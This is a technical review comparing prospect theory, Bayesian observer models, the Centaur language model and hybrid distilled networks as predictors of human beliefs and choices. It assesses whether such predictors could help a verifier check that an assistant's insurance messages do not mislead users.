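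When the training and test data came from the same subject pool, the flexible methods were slightly more accurate for most pools. Across pools, the 81 per cent forecast interval for this ratio was 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory and 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The lower ends are identical, so the random forest sometimes transferred well. But its bad cases were worse, and those matter more for a safety argument.

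To test whether the random forest had learned the quirks of particular groups of people, Andrews and colleagues restricted the analysis to pools that had seen the same lotteries. The forecast intervals for all the methods then became nearly identical. The flexible methods' predictions had worsened mainly when the lotteries changed, and much less when only the people did. A likely reason is that a formula such as Σ π(p)·v(x) extends to payoffs outside the training data, while a random forest can only return averages of responses it has already seen.

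The comparison by Thomas and colleagues fits this reading reasonably well. Their laboratory and online problems came from the same space of gambles, and the main change was in how people responded. BEAST's error of 2.53 was only slightly better than the network's 2.77, and the random forest beat both, so BEAST's basis in theory helped it little when the respondents changed. Together, the studies support using flexible models or hybrids when the training data cover both the people and the problems that matter. A theory is the safer choice for new problems, but neither kind of model is reliable for new people without some data from them.

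Most of the messages that the insurance requirement covers will not resemble anything in a training set, and the assistant decides which ones people see. A learned predictor would therefore be used under the conditions where Andrews and colleagues found flexible methods weakest. Their forecast interval is still useful to a verifier, because it comes with a stated probability and can be used without understanding the inside of the model. The basic version assumes that new domains arise in the same way as the old ones, and a modified version allows the target domain to come from a different distribution. Both apply to the average error over a domain, so a predictor could stay within its interval and still be wrong by 0.30 about one paraphrase of one clause.

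## What can a language model trained on psychology experiments predict?

The models of risky choice take a gamble as a short row of numbers, so they cannot predict how people will perform on a memory test or respond to a message about an insurance policy. A language model can take any situation described in words as input. Centaur is the best-known attempt to turn one into a general predictor of human behaviour, or a foundation model of cognition. In principle, a verifier could give such a predictor the assistant's actual message and have it predict what the user will say or do next.

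### How Centaur works

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) began with a dataset called Psych-101, which holds transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The experiments include memory tests, category learning, planning tasks and choices between gambles (including choices13k). Many are bandit problems, in which a person chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. Binz and colleagues picked experiments that had public data on every trial and that they could rewrite as text without losing much information.

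Each transcript covers one person's whole session. In a category-learning experiment, it opens with the instructions and then lists, for each trial, which shape the person saw, which key they pressed and which key was correct. Special markers surround the person's responses. A session can run to about 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so by the later trials the text contains a long record of the person's earlier responses.

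The starting point was Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues left those parameters unchanged and added small trainable components called low-rank adapters. Where a layer of the original network multiplies its input X by a matrix W, the adapted layer computes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂.

Training leaves W fixed and adjusts L₁ and L₂, while α controls the size of the correction. L₁ and L₂ have few parameters because they are only 8 numbers wide. For a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W has 64 million entries, while L₁ and L₂ together have 128,000. Over the whole network, the adapters increase the number of parameters by 0.15 per cent. Centaur is therefore Llama with a small correction, and much of its ability to handle unfamiliar experiments presumably comes from Llama's training on ordinary text.

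Fine-tuning used the standard objective for language models, which is to give a high probability to the next token. However, only the tokens of human responses, not those of the instructions or feedback, counted towards the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Centaur could learn to use anything in the preceding text that helped to predict a response, including the instructions, the current stimulus and the person's earlier choices. The objective does not favour any of these sources, and much of the later dispute is about which of them Centaur came to rely on.

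### New people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the remaining 10 per cent. They compared it with untuned Llama and with cognitive models built by hand for particular tasks. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. Each score in the table is an average negative log-likelihood. The figure in brackets is exp(−score), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to what people did.

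| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out participants | 0.44 (0.64) | 0.58 (0.56) | 0.56 (0.57) |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 (0.60) | 0.63 (0.53) | 0.61 (0.54) |
| Three-armed bandit | 0.42 (0.66) | 0.62 (0.54) | 0.98 (0.38) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (0.19) | 1.92 (0.15) | none |

On held-out participants, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the cognitive models. The advantage per choice is modest, but it appeared in nearly every experiment.

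The new cover story was for the two-step task. In the usual version, which Psych-101 contains, a person picks one of two spaceships, each of which normally flies to a particular planet, and then picks an alien there who may hand over treasure. The test version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets and the aliens with genies in lamps. Centaur predicted choices about as well as it had on the original, so it had not merely memorised the wording. But it may not have needed millions of human choices to predict this well. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models a description of the two-step task without training them on it. Those models fit human choices almost as well as Centaur did, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant.

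In the three-armed bandit task, known as Maggie's farm, people choose between apple trees that give apples of different sizes. Psych-101 has bandits with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three, so the structure was new but similar to those in the dataset. The cognitive model did very badly, scoring 0.98, which is close to the 1.10 from giving each tree a probability of one third. This result seems to contradict the finding of Andrews and colleagues that theories transfer to new problems better than flexible methods do.

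The comparison put the cognitive model at a disadvantage, however, because Binz and colleagues took its parameters from the most similar experiment in the training data. That experiment was a two-armed bandit called the horizon task, where people earned around 50 points per choice. The apples in the example transcript measure between 1 and 10 centimetres. Unless someone rescaled the rewards, a parameter for how much one extra point matters would have been badly wrong for one extra centimetre. A human modeller would notice and correct this mismatch, and a language model receives the units as part of the text.

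Logical reasoning was the most remote of the three tests, since Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept such experiments out of Psych-101. Fine-tuning on other tasks still improved the score from 1.92 to 1.65. This score averages over two kinds of response, so it does not measure how well Centaur predicted the reasoning alone. The 3,543 participants gave 28 responses each, but the test had only 20 questions. The other responses included estimates of their own performance on scales with many possible values, which are harder to predict exactly. Guessing evenly among the five possible answers to each question would score 1.61, but because of these other responses, Centaur's 1.65 does not establish that it did no better than a guess on the questions.

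A similar problem affects the part of Psych-101 that most resembles the insurance example. In two experiments on probabilistic reasoning, 128 people typed in estimates such as the probability that the weather in England on a random day is icy and not frosty. These experiments supplied 19,740 responses, less than 0.2 per cent of the dataset. *Centaur*, the preprint of the same work (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), reports scores of 2.37 for Centaur and 2.64 for untuned Llama, and lists no cognitive model for comparison. Centaur therefore typically gave a probability of about 0.09 to the exact number a person typed. This measure gives no credit for near misses, so it does not show whether Centaur's forecasts were usually within 10 percentage points, as the insurance specification would require.

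All the scores so far come from predicting one response at a time, with the person's true earlier responses in the text. Simulating a whole conversation means feeding the model's own responses back into it, because there are no true ones to supply. Binz and colleagues tried this on three tasks and call it a much stronger test. On the horizon task, simulated participants averaged 54.12 points and real ones 52.78, and a statistical test supported the claim that the two averages were within 3 points of each other. On the two-step task, the simulated participants varied in strategy much as people do: some planned ahead, some repeated choices that had been rewarded, and others mixed the two.

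The remaining task came from a study in which people tried to predict the moves of either other people or an artificial agent in economic games. Like the original participants, Centaur predicted the people's moves much more accurately (64 per cent) than the agent's (35 per cent). These results are encouraging, but the tasks had few options and clear rewards. The results don't show how quickly errors accumulate when each simulated response is a paragraph of conversation.

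### How much depends on size

Binz and colleagues also trained a smaller version, Minitaur, in the same way, starting from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. It predicted well close to its training data but generalised less robustly to new experiments. This is a problem for a verifier, because the usual held-out test would make the small model look almost as good as the large one.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, later fine-tuned fourteen language models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. Their main comparisons used eight models with similar context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once). On held-out participants, these eight scored between 0.509 and 0.537, and their reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524. With enough adapter capacity, even a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the reproduction.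 Adding more participants of the same kind gave diminishing improvements. For the largest model, successive doublings of the data improved the score by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008.

On eighteen experiments from outside Psych-101, the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger ones were clearly better. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best untuned one, a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 0.869, although all fourteen had beaten it on held-out participants. Oh and Gobet conclude that the range of experiments in the training data limits these models more than their capacity does. They did not vary the number of training experiments, so they could not measure how quickly a wider range would help.

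### What Centaur beat

The claim that the learned predictor "outperforms cognitive models" rests mostly on comparisons with models other than the Bayesian observer. In the preprint, Binz and colleagues list fourteen baseline models. Several are theories of value, such as prospect theory for gambles and hyperbolic discounting for choices between money now and more money later. Others are learning rules. The most widely used is the Rescorla–Wagner model, which covers seven tasks and moves its estimate of an option's value part of the way towards each new reward. Despite its name, the "rational model", used for six tasks, is a table of how often people give each response when a particular response is the best one, and it does not update beliefs.

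One of the fourteen does revise beliefs in a Bayesian way. GP-UCB starts with a prior over how rewards vary across related options and updates it after each reward. This yields an expected reward mᵢ and an uncertainty sᵢ for each option i, and the model then makes the probability of choosing i proportional to

exp(β(mᵢ + e^γ·sᵢ)),

where β sets how consistently people follow these values and γ sets how much uncertainty attracts them. It covers two bandit tasks. Centaur beat it by 1.83 to 2.76 on one and by 0.64 to 1.05 on the other, but untuned Llama beat it on both as well. Neither task involves anyone telling the participant anything. The results therefore say very little about whether a Bayesian observer or Centaur would better predict a reader of insurance clauses.

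The baselines were also at a disadvantage because Binz and colleagues fitted each one with a single set of parameters for all the participants in the training data, then applied it to new people. Prospect theory fitted in this way makes the same prediction for everyone who faces a given gamble, whereas Centaur can use the transcript of a person's earlier choices. If someone has taken the safe option in each of the last ten problems, Centaur can predict an eleventh safe choice. Binz and colleagues used shared parameters because they wanted to predict people outside the training data. But one could fit a theory's parameters to the early part of a new person's session and predict the rest, which would give the theory some of the information Centaur has.

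In the preprint, Binz and colleagues tested how much Centaur's predictions depend on a participant's history. They first estimated the noise ceiling for choices13k and for an experiment on choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. Centaur substantially exceeded both ceilings. A model can do so because the ceiling is usually estimated as if each response depended only on the problem, whereas a person's responses to different problems are related. When Binz and colleagues prompted Centaur to predict each response independently, without the history, it performed only as well as the cognitive models, at roughly half of the estimated ceiling.

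On choices13k, prospect theory with shared parameters scored 0.66 and a coin toss would score 0.69, so matching prospect theory there is not much of an achievement. The specialised models in the earlier studies of gambles also had no history, and did far better by their own measure. BEAST-GB, for example, captured 96 per cent of the predictable variation in the same dataset, although it predicted the proportion of a group choosing each option instead of single choices. An assistant has no history when it writes its first message to a new user, and for such cases the evidence from choices13k favours a specialised model over Centaur.

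### Does Centaur use the task?

Several critics have asked whether Centaur responds to the experiment at all or mainly continues a pattern of key presses. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated the task information from the choice history. They found that Centaur could outperform the cognitive models when the text contained no psychological task, and that on other tasks it did worse than those models without the choice history. They attribute much of its advantage to sequential dependencies, the relationships between a person's successive choices.

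Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on altered versions of the four tasks on which it had done best. One version deleted the instructions, another replaced them with a false instruction to always answer J, and a third deleted everything except the choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or falsified, and on two when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

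The results are striking, but they support a weaker conclusion than that. Deleting the instructions still leaves much of the information about the task. In the gardening task, where people learn which trees to plant, every trial still describes the tree, the person's decision and the points that planting it would have earned. The false instruction is also an ambiguous test, because the transcript shows that the person has often pressed something other than J. A good predictor should therefore predict that the person's next choice won't follow the instruction.

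The choices-only result also depends on the quality of the baselines. In the preprint's table, these four tasks have the widest gaps between Centaur and the cognitive models. The cognitive model for the gardening task scored 0.91, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving planting and rejecting equal probability, so beating it takes little knowledge of people. Liu and Ding report that Centaur predicted significantly better from the original text than from any of the altered versions, so it uses some of what they removed.

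People tend to repeat their choices, and they differ from one another in ways that last throughout an experiment. A predictor that uses choice history may therefore have learned something true about them, and ignoring these patterns would make its predictions less accurate. The Rescorla–Wagner baseline also includes a term for repeating the previous choice.

Oh and Gobet ran the largest test of what such models use, on 27 experiments and eight of their own fine-tuned models. They measured how much of a model's advantage over chance survives a change to the text:

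R = (ln k − NLL_altered) / (ln k − NLL_original),

where k is the number of response options, NLL is the negative log-likelihood and ln k is the score for guessing evenly. R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 at chance. Deleting the instructions reduced R only to 0.84. They then also replaced the content of the stimuli and feedback with vague phrases, so that a participant received "some points" instead of 50, while keeping the layout of each trial. R fell to −0.12. With only a minimal instruction and the choice history, it was −0.26. Averaged over many experiments, then, history alone is useless to these models, and the result of Xie and Zhu holds only for certain sequential tasks.

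Another test shuffled the order of the earlier trials. This barely changed the models' predictions in an experiment where people judged which of three objects was the odd one out, and where the trials were independent. It did change them in an experiment where each offer depended on the person's previous answer. We would expect both results if the models had learned how the tasks work.

This is good evidence against the strong claim that fine-tuned models ignore the task. It is weaker evidence about Centaur, because the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, a fifth of Centaur's size. Removing content also produces transcripts full of "some points", which are unlike anything in the training data. A negative R means that the models did worse than even guessing, so they must have been confidently wrong about some responses. Part of the collapse may therefore be due to the unfamiliar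 wording rather than the loss of useful information. Such errors are still a problem for a verifier, because a predictor should ideally become less certain as its input becomes less familiar.

The instructions mattered least of any part of the text. In Psych-101, the stimuli are mostly short and repetitive, such as the leafiness of a tree on a numerical scale, while the instructions are written in continuous prose. A persuasive message looks more like the instructions than like a stimulus, so a model could pass the tests of Oh and Gobet and still make little use of the kind of text that an assistant produces.

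### Why a good score can hide the effect of a message

A safety argument depends on how a person's response would change if the message were different. A predictor can score well on average without predicting this change. Suppose an insurer sends half its users a plain message about a plan and the other half a slanted one, then asks them all whether they think the plan covers a treatment. Half of the users in each group are trusting, and 80 per cent of these say yes after the plain message and 90 per cent after the slanted one. The rest are cautious, and 10 per cent of these say yes after the plain message and 20 per cent after the slanted one. Each user's earlier answers show which type they are. The table compares the best possible predictors that use different parts of this information.

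| Information used | Predicted share saying yes | Negative log-likelihood | Predicted effect of the slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and message | 80 or 90 per cent if trusting, 10 or 20 if cautious | 0.413 | 10 points |
| History only | 85 per cent if trusting, 15 if cautious | 0.423 | None |
| Message only | 45 per cent if plain, 55 if slanted | 0.688 | 10 points |
| Neither | 50 per cent | 0.693 | None |

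The history-only predictor, which ignores the message, has a negative log-likelihood within 0.01 of the best possible, but a verifier who relied on it would conclude that slanting the message is harmless. The predictor that uses only the message gets the average effect exactly right and scores hardly better than a coin toss. Choosing between them by negative log-likelihood would therefore favor the history-only predictor, which is useless for measuring the effect of slanting. Because it gives the same b(m) for every message m, either all messages meet the insurance requirement for a given user and b*, or none does.

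Centaur is not as extreme as this, since its predictions worsen when the content is removed. But the headline comparison of 0.44 with 0.56 cannot show how close it comes to that extreme. A more direct test would keep the history fixed, change only the message, and compare the predicted change in responses with the difference between people randomly assigned to each message. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol and one of Centaur's main critics, makes a related complaint in a comment on *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog. He writes that in all 160 experiments, the evaluation measured how well Centaur predicted withheld data, not the effect of a manipulation that tested a hypothesis.

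### Superhuman participants

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) report that Centaur behaved in "wildly implausible" ways when they made simple changes to an experiment or gave it absurd instructions. Bowers gives two examples in a blog comment. In a digit-span test, where people hear or read a string of digits and repeat it, Centaur could often recall 256 digits correctly, while people manage about seven. In a reaction-time task, it could respond accurately in one millisecond, or in whatever time the experimenters asked for.

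Digit span is one of the tasks in Psych-101, and Centaur predicts held-out participants on it much better than the baseline does (0.55 against 0.94, where lower is better). Its training data therefore included people forgetting digits, and it could predict their responses on lists like those in the experiments. But it had apparently not learned the memory limit that explains the forgetting, and nothing kept its responses within that limit outside the range of the training data.

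The same failure could matter in the insurance case even without an absurd instruction. Suppose an assistant states an important exclusion early in a long conversation and then describes the plan's benefits at length. A reader with an ordinary memory may have forgotten the exclusion by the end. A predictor with near-perfect recall would still take it into account, so it would underestimate the reader's belief that the plan covers the treatment and make the conversation appear safer than it was.

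The response from Centaur's developers is known second-hand, through Bowers. Bowers and colleagues submitted their criticism to *Nature*, and Bowers says the editor declined to publish the exchange because the developers had already conceded that their model is not a theory and that nobody should expect it to match people under extreme conditions. That position is reasonable for a tool that helps psychologists look for readable theories, one of the uses that Binz and colleagues demonstrate. It is harder to reconcile with their preprint, which assesses Centaur against criteria for a unified model of the mind and counts robust behaviour in the face of "the unexpected, and the unknown" as fulfilled. In any case, the insurance requirement also covers extreme inputs.

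### Psych-201 and later models

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduces Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101. The dataset contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments, about 2.4 times as many responses and 3.5 times as many participants as Psych-101, and it covers a wider range of tasks. Binz and colleagues had acknowledged that Psych-101 was heavily biased towards Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations and lacked information about individual differences. Psych-201 adds cross-cultural studies and studies of children's development, and it records details such as participants' age and nationality. These additions may prove more useful to a verifier than the increase in size, because neither theories nor flexible models of risky choice transferred reliably to new populations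 without data from them.

The finding in the paper's title, as Oh and Gobet summarise it, is that post-training reduces the match with human behaviour across model families, sizes and training objectives. Post-training is the further training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant that follows instructions. Because of this finding, Oh and Gobet fine-tuned only models without post-training. The finding also counts against a simpler alternative to Centaur, asking an ordinary chat assistant to play the user.

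*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026) uses publicly available training and test sets drawn from Psych-201. Oh and Gobet list other models trained on material from outside the laboratory: Be.FM, trained on the behavioural science literature; Socrates, on large social surveys with demographic information; and HumanLLM, on social media. Surveys and social media posts are more directly about people's beliefs than bandit problems are, but a record of someone's opinions does not show what changed those opinions.

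Some limits of Psych-101 are likely to persist. The developers' web page for Centaur, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, says that most of the training experiments involve pressing buttons and recommends phrasing new ones in the same style. A verifier could do this by having the simulated user press one key for "covered" and another for "not covered", but the user would then be answering a quiz instead of having a conversation. Psych-201, like its predecessor, includes each participant in only one experiment, a gap that Oh and Gobet consider structural. A model trained on it can learn how people gamble and how they judge probabilities, but not whether people who gamble cautiously also doubt what they read.

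## What do networks capture that Bayesian models miss?

Centaur's scores don't show how a Bayesian observer compares with a network. A fairer test gives both the same human judgments, in tasks that suit the Bayesian model. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) ran such a test in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, using four tasks in which people learn a rule from examples. People do something similar when they read an insurance policy and infer from a few covered treatments what else the plan might cover.

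### Training a network to imitate Bayes

Bayesian distillation with Behavioral Tuning has two stages. In the first, distillation, a neural network learns to imitate a Bayesian model from simulated data. A program samples a hypothesis from the model's prior and generates examples from it. The network receives only the examples and is trained to predict whether a further item fits the hypothesis. The best possible predictions weight each hypothesis by how often it produces those examples in the simulation, and these weights are the Bayesian posterior. The network therefore learns to approximate Bayes' rule without anyone computing a posterior, which for many models would require summing over an unmanageable number of hypotheses.

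The second stage fine-tunes the network on real people's answers, so its predictions no longer have to follow the original prior, the original likelihood or Bayes' rule. Bourgin and colleagues pretrained a network in much the same way, but on BEAST, a theory of choice, rather than on a model of belief as here.

Each network has about 30 million parameters and was not pretrained on ordinary text. It is given none of the person's earlier responses, except for a few answers within the current set of objects in one task, so it cannot do well by continuing a pattern of key presses, as critics suspect Centaur of doing. Lake and colleagues compared these networks with the original Bayesian model, a network trained only by distillation, and a network trained only on human data.

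### The number game

In the number game, a hidden program generates certain numbers between 1 and 100. Participants see a few of them and judge which others the program is likely to generate. The standard Bayesian model, which Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in 1999, has 5,084 hypotheses. Some are mathematical, such as "even numbers", "multiples of 6" or "numbers ending in 8", and the rest are intervals, such as "50 to 60". The prior sets how strongly to favour mathematical hypotheses over intervals, and medium-sized intervals over others.

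The likelihood assumes that the program picks each example at random from the numbers its rule allows. If hypothesis h allows |h| numbers, each example has probability 1/|h|, so after m examples

P(h | examples) ∝ P(h) × (1/|h|)^m

for every hypothesis that allows all the examples. Any other hypothesis gets zero.

Suppose the examples are 66 and 78, which are both even and both multiples of 6. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only 16 multiples of 6, so the examples favour "multiples of 6" by a factor of (50/16)², or about 9.8. The model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" a probability of 0.05. The reasoning is sound, because if the rule were "even numbers", it would be something of a coincidence for both examples to be divisible by 6.

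People largely miss the coincidence. To interpret the tuned network's predictions, Lake and colleagues approximated them with a weighted mixture of a few of the original hypotheses, in which "even numbers" had a weight of 0.46. The two models therefore disagree about numbers such as 20, which is even but not a multiple of 6.

Given the examples 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian model assigns a probability of 0.89 to "multiples of 8". The mixture for the tuned network assigns 0.26 to that hypothesis, 0.24 to "numbers ending in 8" and 0.17 to "even numbers". The Bayesian model discards a hypothesis after a single counterexample, so 80 rules out "numbers ending in 8", but people's answers were still partly consistent with that hypothesis. People also accepted the other numbers in the 80s, which the tuned network failed to predict.

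Lake and colleagues fine-tuned on human answers to 178 sets of examples and tested on 51 others. The log-likelihood in the table is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigned to people's answers, so closer to zero is better. The last two columns compare the predicted and actual proportions of people who accepted each number. The error is the root mean squared error, so 0.10 means a typical miss of 10 percentage points.

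| Model | Log-likelihood | Correlation with people | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | −31,332.6 | 0.66 | 0.302 |
| Network, distillation only | −31,435.7 | 0.65 | 0.307 |
| Network, human data only | −31,465.2 | 0.54 | 0.221 |
| Network, both stages | −28,157.9 | 0.81 | 0.153 |
| Bayesian, prior fitted to people | −31,419.3 | 0.67 | 0.301 |
| Bayesian, prior and likelihoods fitted | −28,736.7 | 0.78 | 0.166 |

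The distilled network is almost a copy of the Bayesian model (their predictions correlate at 0.997), so the gain from fine-tuning comes from human answers that the Bayesian model gets wrong. People departed from the Bayesian model regularly enough for the network to learn these differences from 178 sets and predict them on new ones. The typical error fell from 30 percentage points to 15. Some of the remaining error must be noise, since each proportion comes from a limited number of people, but 15 points still exceeds the 10 that the insurance requirement allows.

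The network trained only on human data has the worst log-likelihood and correlation, and it ranks the numbers poorly, but its error in predicting the proportions is 8 points lower than the Bayesian model's. A verifier whose tolerance is in percentage points might reasonably prefer it, so which model looks better can depend on the measure.

A similar mistake could matter in the insurance case. Suppose the assistant truthfully names two covered treatments, both physiotherapy after surgery. A reader who reasoned like the Bayesian model would suspect that the plan covers physiotherapy only after surgery, since a broader rule would probably have produced more varied examples. A reader who resembles the participants may settle on the simpler rule that the plan covers physiotherapy. If the user has a bad back but hasn't had surgery, the Bayesian observer would underestimate how strongly the user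 believes they are covered, and the verifier could approve a message that breaks the limit.

### Three more tasks

The other tasks gave the same ranking for the fully trained network, though for different reasons. The table gives log-likelihoods on held-out human answers.

| Task | Bayesian | Distillation only | Human data only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical concepts | −79,023.3 | −77,249.9 | −106,926.3 | −69,423.8 |
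| Shepard concepts | −5,554.4 | −5,601.1 | −5,924.7 | −5,260.8 |
| Compositional rules | not computed | −466.4 | −1,653.6 | −343.6 |

In the logical-concept task, people saw sets of shapes and learned which ones counted as "wudsy" under a rule such as "the largest blue object in the set". They were right 78 per cent of the time, while always answering no would have been right 56 per cent of the time. The Bayesian model is the best of 21 models from the original study, and its noise parameters treated about half of the object labels as random. Lake and colleagues removed this noise from the model they distilled, so that the network would learn how people depart from the rules during fine-tuning. The tuned network favoured simpler rules than the distilled one. Most of the test concepts had also appeared in fine-tuning, but on 11 that had not, tuning still improved the log-likelihood by at least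 482 points in each of five runs. The proportional gain was modest, with the error on the last eight sets of each sequence falling from 0.214 to 0.190.

The Shepard task asks people to sort objects that differ in shape, colour and size into two categories, with no record of earlier trials on the screen. Unlike the Bayesian model, the tuned network received each person's age group (18 to 21 or 60 to 87) and the number of practice blocks they had completed. Some of its advantage may come from this information, which a Bayesian model could in principle also use. The improvement carried over between studies. A network tuned on an earlier study by other researchers scored −5,331.1 on this one, close to the −5,298.7 of a network tuned on the study itself.

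Even after tuning, the simulated participants learned better than the real ones. In the younger group, they were right 86.9 per cent of the time, compared with 78.6 per cent for real participants. In the older group, the figures were 77.7 and 65.9 per cent. A verifier who used such a model to check that readers understand an explanation would overestimate their understanding, and by more for older readers.

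In the compositional task, people learned from 14 examples how strings of invented words translate into rows of coloured circles, and then translated new strings. About a fifth of their answers broke the rules. One common mistake, giving one circle for each word, accounted for 24.4 per cent of human errors, 10.4 per cent of the distilled network's and 44.4 per cent of the tuned network's. Another, keeping the words in their original order where a rule reversed them, accounted for 23.3 per cent of people's errors involving that rule, none of the distilled network's and 7.0 per cent of the tuned network's. Although its fine-tuning data came from just 166 people, the tuned network had learned what kinds of mistake people make, but not how often they make each.

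Training on human data alone gave the worst log-likelihood in all four tasks, often by a wide margin, so flexibility alone was no advantage at this scale. Lake and colleagues note that distillation becomes unnecessary when the behavioural dataset is very large, which agrees with what Bourgin and colleagues found for gambles.

### Does the fault lie with Bayes' rule?

A Bayesian model can fail because people do not follow Bayes' rule, or because the modeller chose the wrong prior or likelihood. The last two rows of the number-game table help to separate these explanations. The number-game model is simple enough to rewrite as a small neural network with one hidden unit for each hypothesis, so Lake and colleagues could train it on the same human answers as the other networks.

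They first fitted only the prior, giving each of the 5,084 hypotheses its own adjustable probability. The log-likelihood on new sets was slightly worse than the original model's. They then fitted the likelihoods too, so that each hypothesis could assign any probability to any number. The resulting model has 518,569 parameters and a log-likelihood of −28,736.7, which is 2,596 points better than the original. The tuned network improves on the original by 3,175 points, so the fitted model recovers about four fifths of the network's gain.

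This freely fitted model still multiplies priors by likelihoods, as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the original failure in the number game therefore comes from the hand-chosen assumptions, chiefly the size-based likelihood and the requirement that each number be either fully in or fully out of a hypothesis. The remaining fifth might come from Bayes' rule itself, the limited list of hypotheses, the assumption that examples are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, or imperfect training.

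Another way to test Bayes' rule separately from its inputs is to let people supply the inputs. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reanalyses a 2019 experiment that asked people for a prior, likelihoods and a final belief, and compares that final belief with the one Bayes' rule gives from their own numbers. The differences are statistically significant, but the paper describes people as performing the task accurately. This supports the same interpretation, although someone who has just stated a prior and likelihoods may combine them more carefully than someone reading a chat message.

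Fitting the model freely makes it more accurate but harder to interpret. After fitting, the hidden unit labeled "multiples of 6" may give a high probability to 20, which is not a multiple of 6. An auditor can no longer interpret the prior as what people expect, because nobody has specified what the hypotheses contain. The use of Bayes' rule alone would give a verifier little reason to choose this model over an ordinary network.

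### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

A common charge against Bayesian models of the mind is that they can fit any behaviour. For a single yes-or-no question this is easy to prove. If a belief moves from p to q, and neither is 0 or 1, then Bayes' rule fits the move exactly with a likelihood ratio of

[q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)].

If the modeller can choose the likelihood ratio after seeing a user's answer, a Bayesian model can fit any answer, so no answer counts as evidence against it. Suppose a user's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.60 after reading a message. The modeller can infer that the user gave the message a likelihood ratio of 6. If the probability falls to 0.10 instead, the modeller can infer a ratio of 0.44 and say that the message aroused suspicion.

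The charge that a Bayesian model merely redescribes people's answers is much weaker when the likelihoods are fixed in advance. Tenenbaum's model used a fixed size-based likelihood, so it made definite predictions about 66 and 78, and people's answers contradicted them. Even the freely fitted version had to predict answers for new sets using parameters learned from other sets, which mere redescription could not do. Learned predictors have to pass the same test. For the insurance requirement, the modeller would have to fix a likelihood ratio for each message before anyone reads it.

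### When the likelihoods are known

Some experiments remove the doubt about likelihoods by stating them. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed studies in which people saw balls drawn from one of two cages and judged which cage they came from. Participants knew the contents of both cages and the prior chance of each. The researchers modelled a person's belief b that the balls came from cage A as

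ln[b/(1 − b)] = β₀ + β₁·ln(likelihood ratio) + β₂·ln(prior odds) + noise,

followed by a second step that turns the belief into a choice. The two steps form a very small neural network, which contains Bayes' rule as the special case β₀ = 0 and β₁ = β₂ = 1 with no noise. A person with β₁ greater than β₂ gives the evidence too much weight relative to the prior, and a person with β₂ greater than β₁ does the opposite.

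Bayes' rule was the best single model of people's choices, although a significant share of participants showed one bias or the other. Mu and colleagues also report that people's efficiency was above 96 per cent, meaning their chance of naming the right cage was over 96 per cent of a perfect Bayesian's. This measure overstates how accurate people's beliefs are. In one version of the task, with six balls and an even prior, a perfect Bayesian is right only about 67 per cent of the time, so a coin toss has an efficiency of about 75 per cent. Someone who believes 0.60 when the evidence warrants 0.90 still makes the same choice as a perfect Bayesian, so near-perfect choices are compatible with beliefs well outside a tolerance of 0.10.

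### Beliefs before and after an AI's advice

An insurance buyer does not know how often the assistant is right or how it chooses what to say. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied belief updating in a comparable situation in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process). In each of 160 rounds, 377 participants looked at a photograph of a face and stated the probability that the person was over 21. An AI assistant then announced "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs.

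About half of the participants learned how accurate the AI was. Its recommendation was "over" for 83 per cent of people over 21 and "under" for 70 per cent of people under 21. An "over" recommendation therefore favours "over" by a likelihood ratio of 0.83/0.30, or about 2.8, and an "under" recommendation favours "under" by 0.70/0.17, or about 4.1. The table applies these ratios to four starting beliefs and compares the results with participants' average revised beliefs. The two middle rows use the midpoint of the range that Kovach and colleagues report.

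| Belief in "over 21" before | AI recommendation | Bayes' rule | People's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | Over | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| About 0.45 | Over | 0.69 | About 0.53 |
| About 0.55 | Under | 0.23 | About 0.47 |
| 0.976 | Under | 0.91 | 0.78 |

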